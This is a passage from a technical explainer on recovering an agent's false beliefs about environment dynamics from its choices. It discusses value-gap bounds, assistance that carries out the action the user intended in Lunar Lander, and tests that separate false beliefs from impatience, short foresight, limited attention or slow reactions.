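| 15 | 0.19 | −0.04 | left | 0.14 (hit) | 0.15 |
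| 16 | 0.15 | −0.05 | right | 0.11 (hit) | 0.10 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | right | 0.01 | 0 |

After 20 pushes the mass is back at rest where it started, and the cycle repeats. It swings between 0 and 0.25, jumping over the target from 0.10 to 0.15 or back on each pass. The player expects a hit four times per cycle but never gets one.

The serious mistake on the way out is pushing right on the fifth push. A push to the left would have put the mass at 0.13 after the sixth push, inside the target. Pushing right delays the earliest possible hit to the sixteenth push, and the player misses that chance too by failing to brake on the fifteenth. If a hit is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the player could have got 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The false model puts the earliest possible hit too late, so the player expects only 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 at the start, and actually gets 0.

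#### How this differs from random error

The other 18 pushes in each cycle all belong to a fastest route to the target. An observer who assumed that the player understood the dynamics but sometimes slipped would therefore estimate an error rate of 10%. This assumption gives the same error rate as the recovered model but leads to completely different predictions about what happens next. A player who knew the dynamics and pressed the wrong key 10% of the time would hit the target by the sixth push in at least 59% of attempts, since that is the chance of making five pushes without a slip.

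Ignoring inertia and slipping at random also lead to different predictions for other targets. With a target at 0.10, a player who ignores inertia would score on the fifth push, because the mass happens to land there. Random slips would not make one target so much easier than another.

The exact cycle occurs only if the player never slips. An accidental push to the left on the fourth or fifth turn would produce a hit, so this player can succeed on the first crossing only by making what they would consider a mistake. The observer of a soft-optimal agent should therefore simulate many runs and predict success rates instead of a single path.

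### How much value a false model can cost

Without running the policy, an observer can still limit the loss using only the size of the error in the model. The standard result is the simulation lemma. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest total difference, over all states and policies, between the next-state probabilities of the two models. Placing 10% of the probability on the wrong states gives ε = 0.2, and complete disagreement gives ε = 2. For any policy, the lemma limits the gap between its value under P and its value under P_real to

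γε / [2(1 − γ)²].

This formula counts the same error again at every step, so it can charge the model for misplacing more than all of the probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking the overlap between the two predicted distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ remains after t steps. The overlapping part earns the same reward under both models, and the rest can differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the steps gives

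1/(1 − γ) − 1/[1 − γ(1 − ε/2)].

No smaller bound holds for every pair of models. In the paper's example, one state gives a reward of 1 per step forever under one model, while under the other the agent has a chance of ε/2 per step of moving to a state that gives no reward.

An agent that plans under P can lose up to twice this amount compared with the best policy. It may undervalue the best policy by the full gap and overvalue its own choice by the same gap. (A soft-optimal agent also loses something through its random choices.) With γ = 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10, the figures are:

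| Probability on the wrong states | Original bound on the value gap | Tight bound on the value gap | Bound on the loss from planning under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 90 | 9 | 18 |

The last row, which applies to the player with the mass, contains no information because nobody can lose more than 10 here. The player's predicted position is wrong by only 0.01, half the radius of the target, but the bound treats this as complete disagreement because both models are deterministic and never predict exactly the same state. Lobel and Parr mention related work that measures how far apart the predicted states are, which suits smooth physical systems better.

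*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how a model is trained, because a sharper analysis of the gap is impossible. For an observer, the bound is mainly useful as reassurance when ε is small. When ε is large, only running the policy will show whether the error matters.

### What equivalent models predict

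An observer who knows the agent's internal model only up to a family of equivalent kernels can still predict the agent's errors on other rewards of the form r(s, a). For each such reward, every kernel in the family leads to the same policy, so the agent errs in the same states and loses the same amount of reward whichever kernel it holds.

Equivalent models differ in what will surprise the agent. Take the two equivalent models P and P′ from the earlier example with two states and γ = 0.8, and suppose that P is also the real dynamics. An agent that believes P would see nothing unexpected. An agent that believes P′ expects action a in state 1 to lead to state 0 half the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. After 100 tries the agent would have seen about 40 such transitions instead of the expected 50, two standard deviations too few, and might start to revise its model. Its policy would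 also earn slightly less from state 0 than it expects, 6.5 instead of 6.75.

The difference between believing P and believing P′ leads to an error when rewards depend on the next state. Suppose a bet on action a in state 1 pays 5.5 if the next state is 0 and loses 4.5 otherwise. The agent that believes P′ accepts the bet and loses 0.5 on average each time, while the agent that believes P declines. An observer who could not tell the two agents apart from their earlier choices could not have predicted which one would make this mistake.

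Batra likewise says that a model which reproduces an agent's decisions may be good enough to predict those decisions, but not to predict transitions, simulate the process or transfer to rewards outside the class the observer used.

### When the environment itself changes

If the environment changes as well as the task, the observer needs to know how the agent will revise its beliefs. Suppose the mass in the example becomes twice as heavy and the player is told so. The observer cannot tell from the recovered model whether the player will now expect each push to move it half as far.

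*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can still conclude. It represents the agent's beliefs as a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from other variables and from unobserved influences. The model also determines what would happen if someone set a variable directly. The observer knows how every decision turns out in the original environment, and the paper assumes that the agent's beliefs about those outcomes are true.

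Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Among the original patients, 40% have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 helps all of these patients and treatment 0 helps half of them. Doctors then want to use the AI for people who take a second drug that gives everyone that blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

The other 60% of patients never had that blood pressure, so the records don't show how they would have responded to either treatment if they had. The AI might believe that treatment 1 would help none of them and treatment 0 all of them. It would then expect treatment 1 to help 40% of patients and treatment 0 to help 20% + 60% = 80%, a gap of −0.4. With the opposite beliefs, it would expect treatment 1 to help 100% and treatment 0 to help 20%, a gap of +0.8. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer cannot rule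 out either choice.

An observer can rule out a decision if some alternative beats it even in the worst case. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for changes that set a variable to a known value, whenever this condition fails, some causal model fits all the data and makes the doubtful decision at least as good. In the example, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the original patients had had the relevant blood pressure and the success rates among them were unchanged. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the range.

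The AI's decisions are harder to predict when less is known about the change. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure is different, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much earlier behaviour they have seen. If the observer and the AI know that 90% of the new patients have the relevant level, but not why, the guaranteed gap is −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1, the lowest possible value, for treatment 0.

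Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI's beliefs are true, whereas this problem usually involves false ones, but they also relax the assumption. They allow the AI's probabilities to differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total, which lowers the worst cases from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. They obtained these figures by random sampling, so the exact range is at least that wide. An observer who has already recovered the agent's false beliefs about the original environment could use them instead of the recorded frequencies. This would base the prediction on what the agent actually believes, but the uncertainty about untried conditions would remain.

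### Carrying out what the user expected

When a person controls a machine, the recovered model also suggests a way to help. Reddy and colleagues call it internal-to-real transfer. When the user chooses action a in state s, the assistant looks up where the user expects to go and executes the action b whose real effect is most similar:

b = the action that minimises D( P(· | s, a) ‖ P_real(· | s, b) ).

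D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. If a user on a grid believes that the left button moves them down, the assistant moves them down when they press it. The assistant needs only the two models, not the user's goal. An observer can therefore learn the internal model on tasks with known rewards and then help with tasks whose rewards are unknown.

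For the player with the mass, D is infinite for both pushes, because neither produces exactly the expected state. Suppose the assistant instead minimises the ordinary distance between the expected and real position and speed, and follows the player's push in a tie. When the mass is at rest, the two pushes tie, so the assistant applies the player's push to the right. On the next turn the mass is moving and the player expects it to stop, so the assistant brakes, whichever key the player presses. The mass moves forward by 0.01 every two turns and reaches the target after 22 pushes, twice the 11 the player expected and far more than the minimum of 6. In the two-dimensional simulation of Reddy and colleagues, assisted users likewise tended to move directly to the target instead of swinging around it.

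The method corrects only steps whose immediate effect the user misjudges, so it would not help the walker in the ball task. The walker's mistake is to walk past the early release point, and walking on has exactly the effect the walker expects. Above the target, the walker expects a release to hit with probability 0.8. Because the early release point has already passed, the action whose real effect is closest to this is still to release, which hits with probability 0.1.

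Transfer also needs more than a model that predicts the user's choices. Suppose that in state 1 of the earlier two-state example, action a really leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and action b with probability 0.5. When the user chooses a, an assistant that attributes model P to them executes a, while one that attributes P′ executes b, even though both models fit the user's choices equally well under rewards r(s, a).

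### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested transfer on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites counted as a separate task with a known reward. After 9 to 18 practice episodes, every participant played 45 episodes with help and 45 without, and the researchers varied the order to balance out the effect of practice.

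The fitted model's main feature was a slower game speed. The speed parameter sets how much time passes in the simulated physics at each step. The players' actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower game, where forces are weaker and motion is gentler. Of the seven physical parameters, speed had by far the largest influence on the fit and on how well the resulting help worked, so the researchers then searched over speed alone and kept the other six at their default values.

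With help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. A repeated-measures analysis of variance gave F(1, 11) = 109.58 for success and 126.33 for crashes, with p < 0.0001 for both. Players also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
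| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in the second row. The contrast between the first two rows is what one would hope for from an assistant that replaces the player's action with one that has the effect the player intended. But players still tended to disagree that they had avoided crashing.

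### Did the players really believe the game was slower?

Reddy and colleagues say the success of the help gives them confidence in the recovered model, since nobody can compare it with the players' true beliefs. There are two reasons to be cautious about this inference.

#### Slow reactions

A player may know how fast the game runs and still react too slowly. A reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues asked whether difficulty in choosing actions in real time could explain poor performance without any false belief. In the example with the mass, a player who understands inertia should brake on the fifth push. If this player brakes one turn late, they make the same first six pushes as the player who ignores inertia.

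Reaction delay could also explain why the researchers found a model in which the game runs more slowly. In a slower game, less happens before a late correction, so late corrections look closer to optimal. The fitted models had a parameter for game speed but none for reaction time, so they could account for late actions only by changing the physics.

The same group's earlier work suggests that a short delay is enough to cause frequent crashes, even for a pilot with no false beliefs about the physics. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated pilot on the real game and then made it repeat its previous action with probability 0.85 at every step. Each action therefore lasted 6.7 steps on average, or 0.13 seconds at the game's 50 frames per second. The pilot crashed in 75% of episodes and succeeded in 15%, compared with 3% and 72%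 for a pilot without the delay.

Some of the benefit of assistance may have come from the computer's speed. Two findings from the belief study fit this explanation. Assisted play involved 84 actions per minute, compared with 18 without help, and the craft moved 30% more slowly. The assistant chooses again whenever the state changes, so holding down one key can cause many switches between thrusters.

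The fitted model was also the same for everyone. Some participants played with help before they had produced any data of their own, so the researchers used a model trained on earlier participants. They later confirmed that each person's own unassisted play led to the same model. Either a shared false belief or a limit on human reaction times could explain this.

#### Other help that works

An assistant can also help without modelling what the player believes. The assistant in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* learns the value of each action from experience, discards the actions that are much worse than the best, and executes whichever of the rest is closest to the player's input. It significantly raised success rates and lowered crash rates for 12 human players. A version trained without any pilot helped the delayed pilot about as much as one trained with that pilot, with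 success rates of 29% and 31%. An assistant apparently needs little information about a slow pilot to help it effectively.

*AvE* (2020) describes an assistant that tries to keep the craft easy to control, again without modelling beliefs, and it improved the results of every simulated pilot it was tested on. Reddy (2022), in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, explained the players' errors differently, as the result of misjudging the state of the craft. An assistant that exaggerated the tilt indicator, by an amount fitted to each player, helped them keep the craft level. Play in the same game has therefore improved with assistants that assume the player has false beliefs about dynamics, assistants that assume the player misreads the display, and assistants that have no theory of the player, so the success of any one of them is weak evidence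 for the account behind it. In the example with the mass, the assistant's help amounted to braking whenever the mass moved, and a simple damper would have done that equally well.

#### Tests that would show more

Better evidence would come from predictions that the two explanations do not share:

- Researchers could fit the internal model on eight landing sites and predict the players' actions at the ninth. The rival should be a model with the real physics and a fitted reaction delay, since almost any extra parameter can beat the real physics alone on the data used to fit it.
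- A different goal would be a harder test. One reviewer suggested hovering. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) used a similar second task, in which players fly to a randomly chosen point in the air.
- The game could pause until the player chooses each action. A player with slow reactions should then do much better, while one who underestimates the forces should make the same mistakes as before. Simply running the game more slowly would not separate the explanations, because both predict an improvement.
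- Researchers could apply the estimation method to recordings of the delayed pilot. If it returned a slower game for a pilot that had learned to play at the real speed, the human result would no longer count as evidence of a false belief.
- The help itself needs stronger controls. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* included a placebo assistant that changed nothing, without telling players which assistant they had. For transfer, a more demanding control would be an assistant with a deliberately wrong internal model, such as one that makes the game too fast. If it helped just as much, the details of the recovered belief would not be what mattered.

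### Correcting the belief instead of the action

Transfer doesn't change the user's belief about the dynamics and may even help it persist, because the better the assistant works, the less often the user sees an unexpected effect. If the assistant is removed, the user should start making the old errors again.

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, a robot uses an estimate of how people learn to choose actions meant to bring a person's internal model closer to the real dynamics, while interfering as little as possible. In simulations with two kinds of artificial learner, this corrected the learners' models significantly faster than practice alone. The robot then stopped intervening, except in one case where the learner ignored small errors and so never quite finished learning.

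The researchers also tried it on ten people who used hand gestures to steer a robot arm around four points on a table. Software gave the arm a constant drift in one direction, which the participants had to discover. The robot's model of human learning came from 12 other people who had learned to control the arm without help. When teaching, the robot blended its own commands with the person's, and at first it exaggerated the drift, which presumably made it easier to notice.

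Participants' own commands were significantly closer to the best ones when the robot taught them than when they practised alone (p = 0.001). The researchers used these commands as a substitute for people's beliefs, which they could not measure. It is less clear whether the advantage grew during the session, because the interaction between teaching and time was not significant (p = 0.098). If teaching changed people's beliefs, the improvement should last after the robot stops helping, whereas the benefit of transfer should disappear.

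## Telling a wrong belief from a wrong goal, short foresight or limited attention

Teaching someone the real dynamics helps only if a false belief caused their errors. The estimation methods can't check this because they usually adjust only the agent's believed transition kernel. If the observer is wrong about the agent's patience, goal, foresight or attention, that mistake appears in the estimate as a false belief. Some of these explanations predict exactly the same behaviour in a given task, so more data from that task can't distinguish them, but a suitable change to the task usually can.

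### Impatience

Suppose an agent knows the real dynamics and has discount factor γ′, while the observer assumes a larger value γ. For a reward r(s, a), the agent's Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ′ Σ P_real(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Because γ′ = γ · (γ′/γ), the same equation can take the form

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ [ Σ (γ′/γ) P_real(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + (1 − γ′/γ) · 0 ].

The bracket is what an agent would expect if it believed that each step has probability 1 − γ′/γ of ending the task, with no further reward, and otherwise follows the real dynamics. An agent with discount factor γ and this false belief has the same Q-values as the impatient agent, so it makes each choice as often as the impatient agent does. For γ′ = 0.90 and γ = 0.99, the probability is 1 − 0.90/0.99 = 1/11, or about 9% per step.

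For example, suppose an agent can have either 5 now or 10 in ten steps. With γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth 9.0 now, but with γ′ = 0.90 it is worth only 3.5, so an agent with γ′ usually takes the 5. An observer who assumes 0.99 would conclude that the agent believes there is only a 39% chance that the task will last long enough to collect the later reward.

The confusion remains if the observer's list of states has no end state. Let d be any fixed set of probabilities over the states, and consider the kernel

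P(s′ | s, a) = (γ′/γ) P_real(s′ | s, a) + (1 − γ′/γ) d(s′).

The second term adds the same amount to every Q-value, so it doesn't affect choices. The impatient agent looks like a patient one who expects one step in eleven to move it to a random state, whatever action it takes. If the observer assumes too low a discount factor, the second term becomes negative. The agent then looks as if it overestimates its influence on the next state, as long as no probability in the table falls below zero.

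Adding tasks with rewards of the form r(s, a) does not help, because the argument applies to all of them. Deadlines do not help either, since both agents give a reward k steps away the weight 0.9ᵏ. Batra avoids the issue by comparing only kernels with the same discount factor. According to Rawat and Rust, economists often take the discount factor as known. They cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord that choices can determine the discount factor under certain restrictions on rewards. However, the proof assumes rational expectations, which rules out the false beliefs the observer is looking for.

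A reward that depends on the next state separates an agent who expects the task to end from one who is impatient. For example, a ticket could give a reward of 11 at once if the task ends on the current step. An agent who expects this with probability 1/11 would give up as much as 1 unit of reward for the ticket, while the impatient agent would give up nothing. Patience does not affect the ticket's value because the bet is settled immediately.

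### Strength of preference and randomness of choice

Because the scale parameter σ divides the Q-values, doubling every reward has the same effect on choices as halving σ. An observer who knows the agent's goal, but not how strongly the agent wants it or how consistently it chooses, may mistake the strength of a preference for a belief about the dynamics.

In the ball task, the walker who thinks a release above the target will hit with probability 0.8 values a hit at 5, so the log-odds of releasing are 0.8 × 5 = 4. A second walker who correctly puts the probability at 0.1 but values a hit at 40 has the same log-odds, 0.1 × 40 = 4. An observer who saw only this decision and assumed a hit was worth 5 to both walkers would infer that the second walker also believes the probability is 0.8.

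The decision one pace earlier distinguishes the two walkers. The first usually carries on, while the second almost always releases, because a release there hits with probability 0.8. A misjudged scale can make a preference between two immediate outcomes look stronger or weaker than it is, but it cannot reverse the preference, so the direction of an inferred error is more reliable than its size.

To measure the size, the observer can offer the walker above the target a choice between releasing the ball and using a machine that hits with a stated probability q. The walker chooses each option half the time when q equals the chance it believes the ball has of hitting, whatever a hit is worth and however noisy the choices are. The two walkers would reach this point at q = 0.8 and q = 0.1.

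### A different goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how well the agent pursues it. The paper describes an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner covers all of the agent's rationality, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

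For every policy and every reward, some planner makes them compatible. The proof takes one line, since one can choose the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. The observer in this theorem already knows the whole policy and the environment, so further observation cannot help. Here are four explanations of a walker who releases the ball above the target and misses:

- The walker wants to hit the target and plans well, but ignores inertia.
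- The walker wants nothing and walks this way regardless.
- The walker gets a reward for each action it in fact takes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The walker wants to miss, but its planner reverses every goal and then plans as the first walker does.

The last three seem contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not exclude them. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code turn the policy into the second or third explanation, so these two are always close to the simplest available. The fourth needs only two more minus signs than the first.

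These results hold for programming languages in which such basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to specify, for instance, exactly how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that do not come from the behaviour.

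A known reward is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the walker who wants nothing, the one rewarded for its own actions and the one who wants to miss. But it leaves open the planner, which includes the agent's discounting, foresight, attention and noise as well as its beliefs. By the theorem, every policy still has a planner that produces it from the fixed reward. Methods for recovering an internal model also assume that the agent plans near-optimally under some transition kernel.

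Data from many tasks can test the second assumption. With 10 states and 4 actions, exact choice frequencies from nine suitable tasks determine everything that can be learned from choices when rewards have the form r(s, a). A tenth task provides 30 more independent choice frequencies to check against the recovered model's predictions. This test would usually detect an agent that follows a fixed habit or plans differently for each goal. It would not detect an impatient agent, because a single false kernel leads to the same choices as impatience in every such task.

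The first assumption can also fail, because a participant may not adopt the goal the experimenter sets. A new task can reveal this. Someone who releases the ball directly above the target may be ignoring inertia, or may understand it and be aiming for a point 63 centimetres beyond the target. At half the walking speed, the ball travels only half as far before landing, so a person who ignores inertia will still release it above the target, while one who is aiming too far will release it about 32 centimetres past the target.

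### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

If the reward is uncertain, one option is to estimate it along with the beliefs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* defines the problem with three unknowns: the agent's reward, the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. The method chooses all three to maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded actions and transitions:

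Σ [ log π(a | s; r, P) + log P_real(s′ | s, a) ].

The method starts with a rough estimate of the dynamics based on the recorded transitions. It then improves all the parameters by gradient steps, solving the soft Bellman equation again before each step.

The reward and the beliefs appear only in the first term, and the real dynamics only in the second. If nothing links P to P_real, the two terms can be fitted separately, and the recorded transitions provide no information about the beliefs. The observer then has to infer both the reward and the beliefs from the actions alone, which is the case Armstrong and Mindermann warn about. If the observer requires P to equal P_real, the actions and transitions are both evidence about the same dynamics, but the model no longer allows the agent to have a false belief about them.

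Reddy and colleagues point out that the 2016 experiments imposed this requirement. In those experiments, joint estimation needed less data and estimated rewards and transition models more accurately, both in an artificial decision problem and when the method applied what it had learned to another task. The results support using the method for competent agents but do not show whether it can find a false belief.

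#### Beliefs first, rewards afterwards

Reddy and colleagues first learn the internal model from tasks with known rewards, then hold it fixed and use it to infer the rewards of new tasks. They tested this on the seven-by-seven grid with the simulated user whose buttons were scrambled in the same way in every square.

A user with wrong beliefs about the controls misleads ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the user wants to reach a square on the right but thinks the left button moves right and the right button moves left. The user presses left and moves left. A method that assumes the user knows the buttons would infer that the user wants to be on the left, while a method that has already learned the user's confusion would infer a target on the right.

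For each method, the researchers computed the best policy for the inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward that policy collected, over ten random tasks with ten random seeds each. The two-stage method learned accurate rewards, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed the user's beliefs were correct, failed to learn useful ones. A version of joint estimation that allowed false beliefs did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

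At least part of this advantage comes from extra information, since the two-stage method learns the user's beliefs from tasks with known rewards. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of having some tasks with known goals than for the superiority of one algorithm. The advantage also depends on the user having the same beliefs in both sets of tasks, which the simulation guaranteed.

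Small errors in the first stage could still matter in the second. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a related case, in which a learner infers a reward from an expert whose environment works differently from its own. They prove that the mismatch costs the learner at most

γ R_max D / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest size of a reward and D is the largest total difference between the two environments' next-state probabilities for any state and action. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, misplacing 1% of the probability gives D = 0.02 and a possible loss of 1.8. Misplacing 10% gives 18, when the largest conceivable loss is 20. Their expert is right about its own environment, so the bound does not carry over directly to an agent with false beliefs,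 but it does suggest that rewards inferred with a roughly correct kernel can be far off.

### Short foresight

An agent may know the dynamics but plan only a few steps ahead. Suppose someone does not cross a footbridge to reach a prize five steps away. They may think the bridge will collapse, or they may plan only three steps ahead and never consider the prize. An observer who assumes unlimited foresight would infer in both cases that the person has a false belief about the bridge. The beliefs estimated for the tennis servers likewise depended on how far ahead the researchers assumed the servers planned.

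The observer can distinguish short foresight from a false belief by moving the reward closer or setting a deadline. If the prize is at the far end of the bridge, two steps away, the short-sighted person will cross and the frightened one will not. With a deadline three steps away, someone who looks three steps ahead plans as well as anyone, so any systematic error that remains must have another cause. Impatience is harder to distinguish from a false belief this way, because it reduces the weight of a distant reward gradually, with no cut-off.

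If people plan only a few steps ahead because they lack time, pausing the task between steps should let them plan further ahead. The pauses would also help people with slow reactions, which are suspected in Lunar Lander, but not people with a false belief about the dynamics.

Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on whether people fall short because they cannot optimise or because their beliefs are wrong. They cite as evidence for wrong beliefs the tennis study and laboratory experiments by Mu and colleagues, in which people's beliefs differed from what Bayes' rule implied. In both cases the researchers could calculate what accurate beliefs would have been, which is harder outside a game or a laboratory.

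### Limited attention

A driver who knows that ice is slippery may still fail to take a patch of ice into account. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate such habits of attention from behaviour. They take the reward as known and assume that the agent plans with a construal, a simplified version of the scene that contains only some of the objects. The agent then acts optimally as if the other objects were absent.

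At the start of each episode the agent picks a construal C with probability proportional to

exp[ V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C) ].

V(s, π_C) is the real value of acting on the simplified plan, |C| is the number of objects in it, which represents mental effort, and H is a bias towards or against noticing certain kinds of object. The observer looks for the biases that make the recorded actions most probable, summing over all the construals the agent might have used.

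Within a single episode, an agent with limited attention behaves exactly like one with a false internal model. If a driving agent ignores ice, for example, it acts on a transition kernel in which ice never makes the car slip. The two agents behave differently across situations, because attention depends on the stakes and a fixed false belief does not.

In the simulated driving task of Banerjee and colleagues, reaching the goal earns 100, hitting a traffic cone costs 10, and hitting a parked car costs 100 and ends the episode. Driving on ice makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. Suppose it is equally likely to slip either way, and there is an obstacle on one side. If the obstacle is a cone, crossing the ice costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. If it is a parked car, crossing costs about 0.2 × 200 = 40, because the driver also loses the prize for reaching the goal. Noticing the ice costs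 1 in effort, plus 10 for a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice, or 100 for a driver with a strong bias:

| Driver | Ice beside a cone | Ice beside a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, full attention | avoids it | avoids it |
| Moderate bias against noticing ice | drives over it | avoids it |
| Strong bias against noticing ice | drives over it | drives over it |
| False belief that ice is not slippery | drives over it | drives over it |

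The simulated drivers behaved similarly. The one with the moderate bias drove over the first of two ice patches and avoided the second, while the one with the strong bias drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars. To tell a strong bias from a false belief, the observer can raise the penalty for a crash. If the penalty were 1,000, the expected loss from ignoring the ice would be about 0.2 × 1,100 = 220, and even the driver with the strong bias should take the ice into account, while the driver with the false belief would drive as before.

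#### How well the biases could be recovered

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases in their attention to ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the observer 125 drives from each. The observer estimated the biases accurately for ice and cones but less so for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car is so dangerous that drivers tended to notice it whatever their bias, so their behaviour revealed little about that bias. This method may therefore be least accurate for the most dangerous attention biases.

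They also checked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver's behaviour without modelling inattention. They gave the method the true reward and let it fit the randomness of choice, a rate of purely random actions, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between cones. The fitted policy was noisier than the real one and sometimes missed the goal. It also mostly used only the first of two ice patches, while the real driver used both about equally often. In this case, neither impatience nor an odd preference could reproduce the effects of inattention. The comparison did not include a driver with a fixed false belief about ice, which would have been a closer alternative to inattention.

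A larger test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded real traffic. Each of 215 simulated drivers noticed only one other vehicle at a time, chosen by weighing three rules about relative motion. The method recovered each driver's weights from 80 drives, about 12 minutes of driving. However, each simulated driver's attention stayed fixed for a whole episode. Real drivers shift their attention, and one who notices ice halfway through a manoeuvre would fit neither this model nor one with a fixed false belief.

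### Learning while the observer watches

The methods also assume that the agent's beliefs stay the same throughout the record. Suppose a walker starts out believing that a release above the target hits with probability 0.8, about as firmly as if four of five earlier drops had hit. The walker then decides 20 times whether to release, and sees a drop miss after every decision. By the last decision, the believed probability has fallen to 4/24, or about 0.17. An observer who fits one belief to the whole record would get about 0.30, which the walker believed only briefly, around the ninth decision.

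A learner may also try an action to see what it does. A walker who releases one ball early out of curiosity may not expect it to hit, but the soft-optimal rule counts the choice as evidence that they do. The practice episodes in Lunar Lander reduced these problems, but people's beliefs could still change during the unassisted play used to fit the model.

Splitting the record into early and late parts shows whether the estimate drifts. The monkey cursor experiments used a moving window for this. Drift does not prove that beliefs are changing, because people also get tired or bored. A better test is to hide the outcomes, for example by screening off the floor so that the walker cannot see where the ball lands. A belief that depends on feedback should then stop changing, but drift caused by fatigue should continue.

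### Asking for predictions and correcting the belief

We can test nearly all the rival explanations by asking the agent what will happen next, or by teaching it the real dynamics and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

| Cause of the errors | Predictions when asked | Behaviour after learning the real dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | wrong in the way the recovered model implies | improves |
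| Impatience or a different goal | correct | stays the same |
| Short foresight | correct for the next step, perhaps not for long sequences | stays the same |
| Limited attention | correct, once the question mentions the overlooked object | improves while the reminder lasts |
| Slow reactions | correct | stays the same until the task slows down |

Asking people for predictions is easy, but they may answer from different knowledge than they act on. In the ball-dropping studies, people made the same error about equally often in action and on paper. This supports the explanation that a false belief caused the error, but it would be more convincing if the same individuals made the error in both tasks. Animals cannot answer questions, but researchers can test their predictions by offering them bets with immediate rewards, which do not require patience or long plans.

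Correcting the belief tests the cause more directly. If a walker learns that the ball keeps moving forward and then starts to let go earlier, the wrong belief probably caused the late releases. But the walker also learns from the explanation what the experimenter wants, so someone with a different goal might let go earlier just to comply. A control group could receive an equally long lesson on something irrelevant, such as why a heavy ball falls no faster than a light one.

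The observer can also change the environment so that the recovered belief becomes true. For the agent that values a prize of 10 in ten steps at only 3.5, this means making each step really end the task with probability 1/11. If the agent believed this all along, it should go on choosing as before. If it was merely impatient, it now has a second reason to discount the future, and the prize should be worth only about 1.3 to it once it has learned the new rule.
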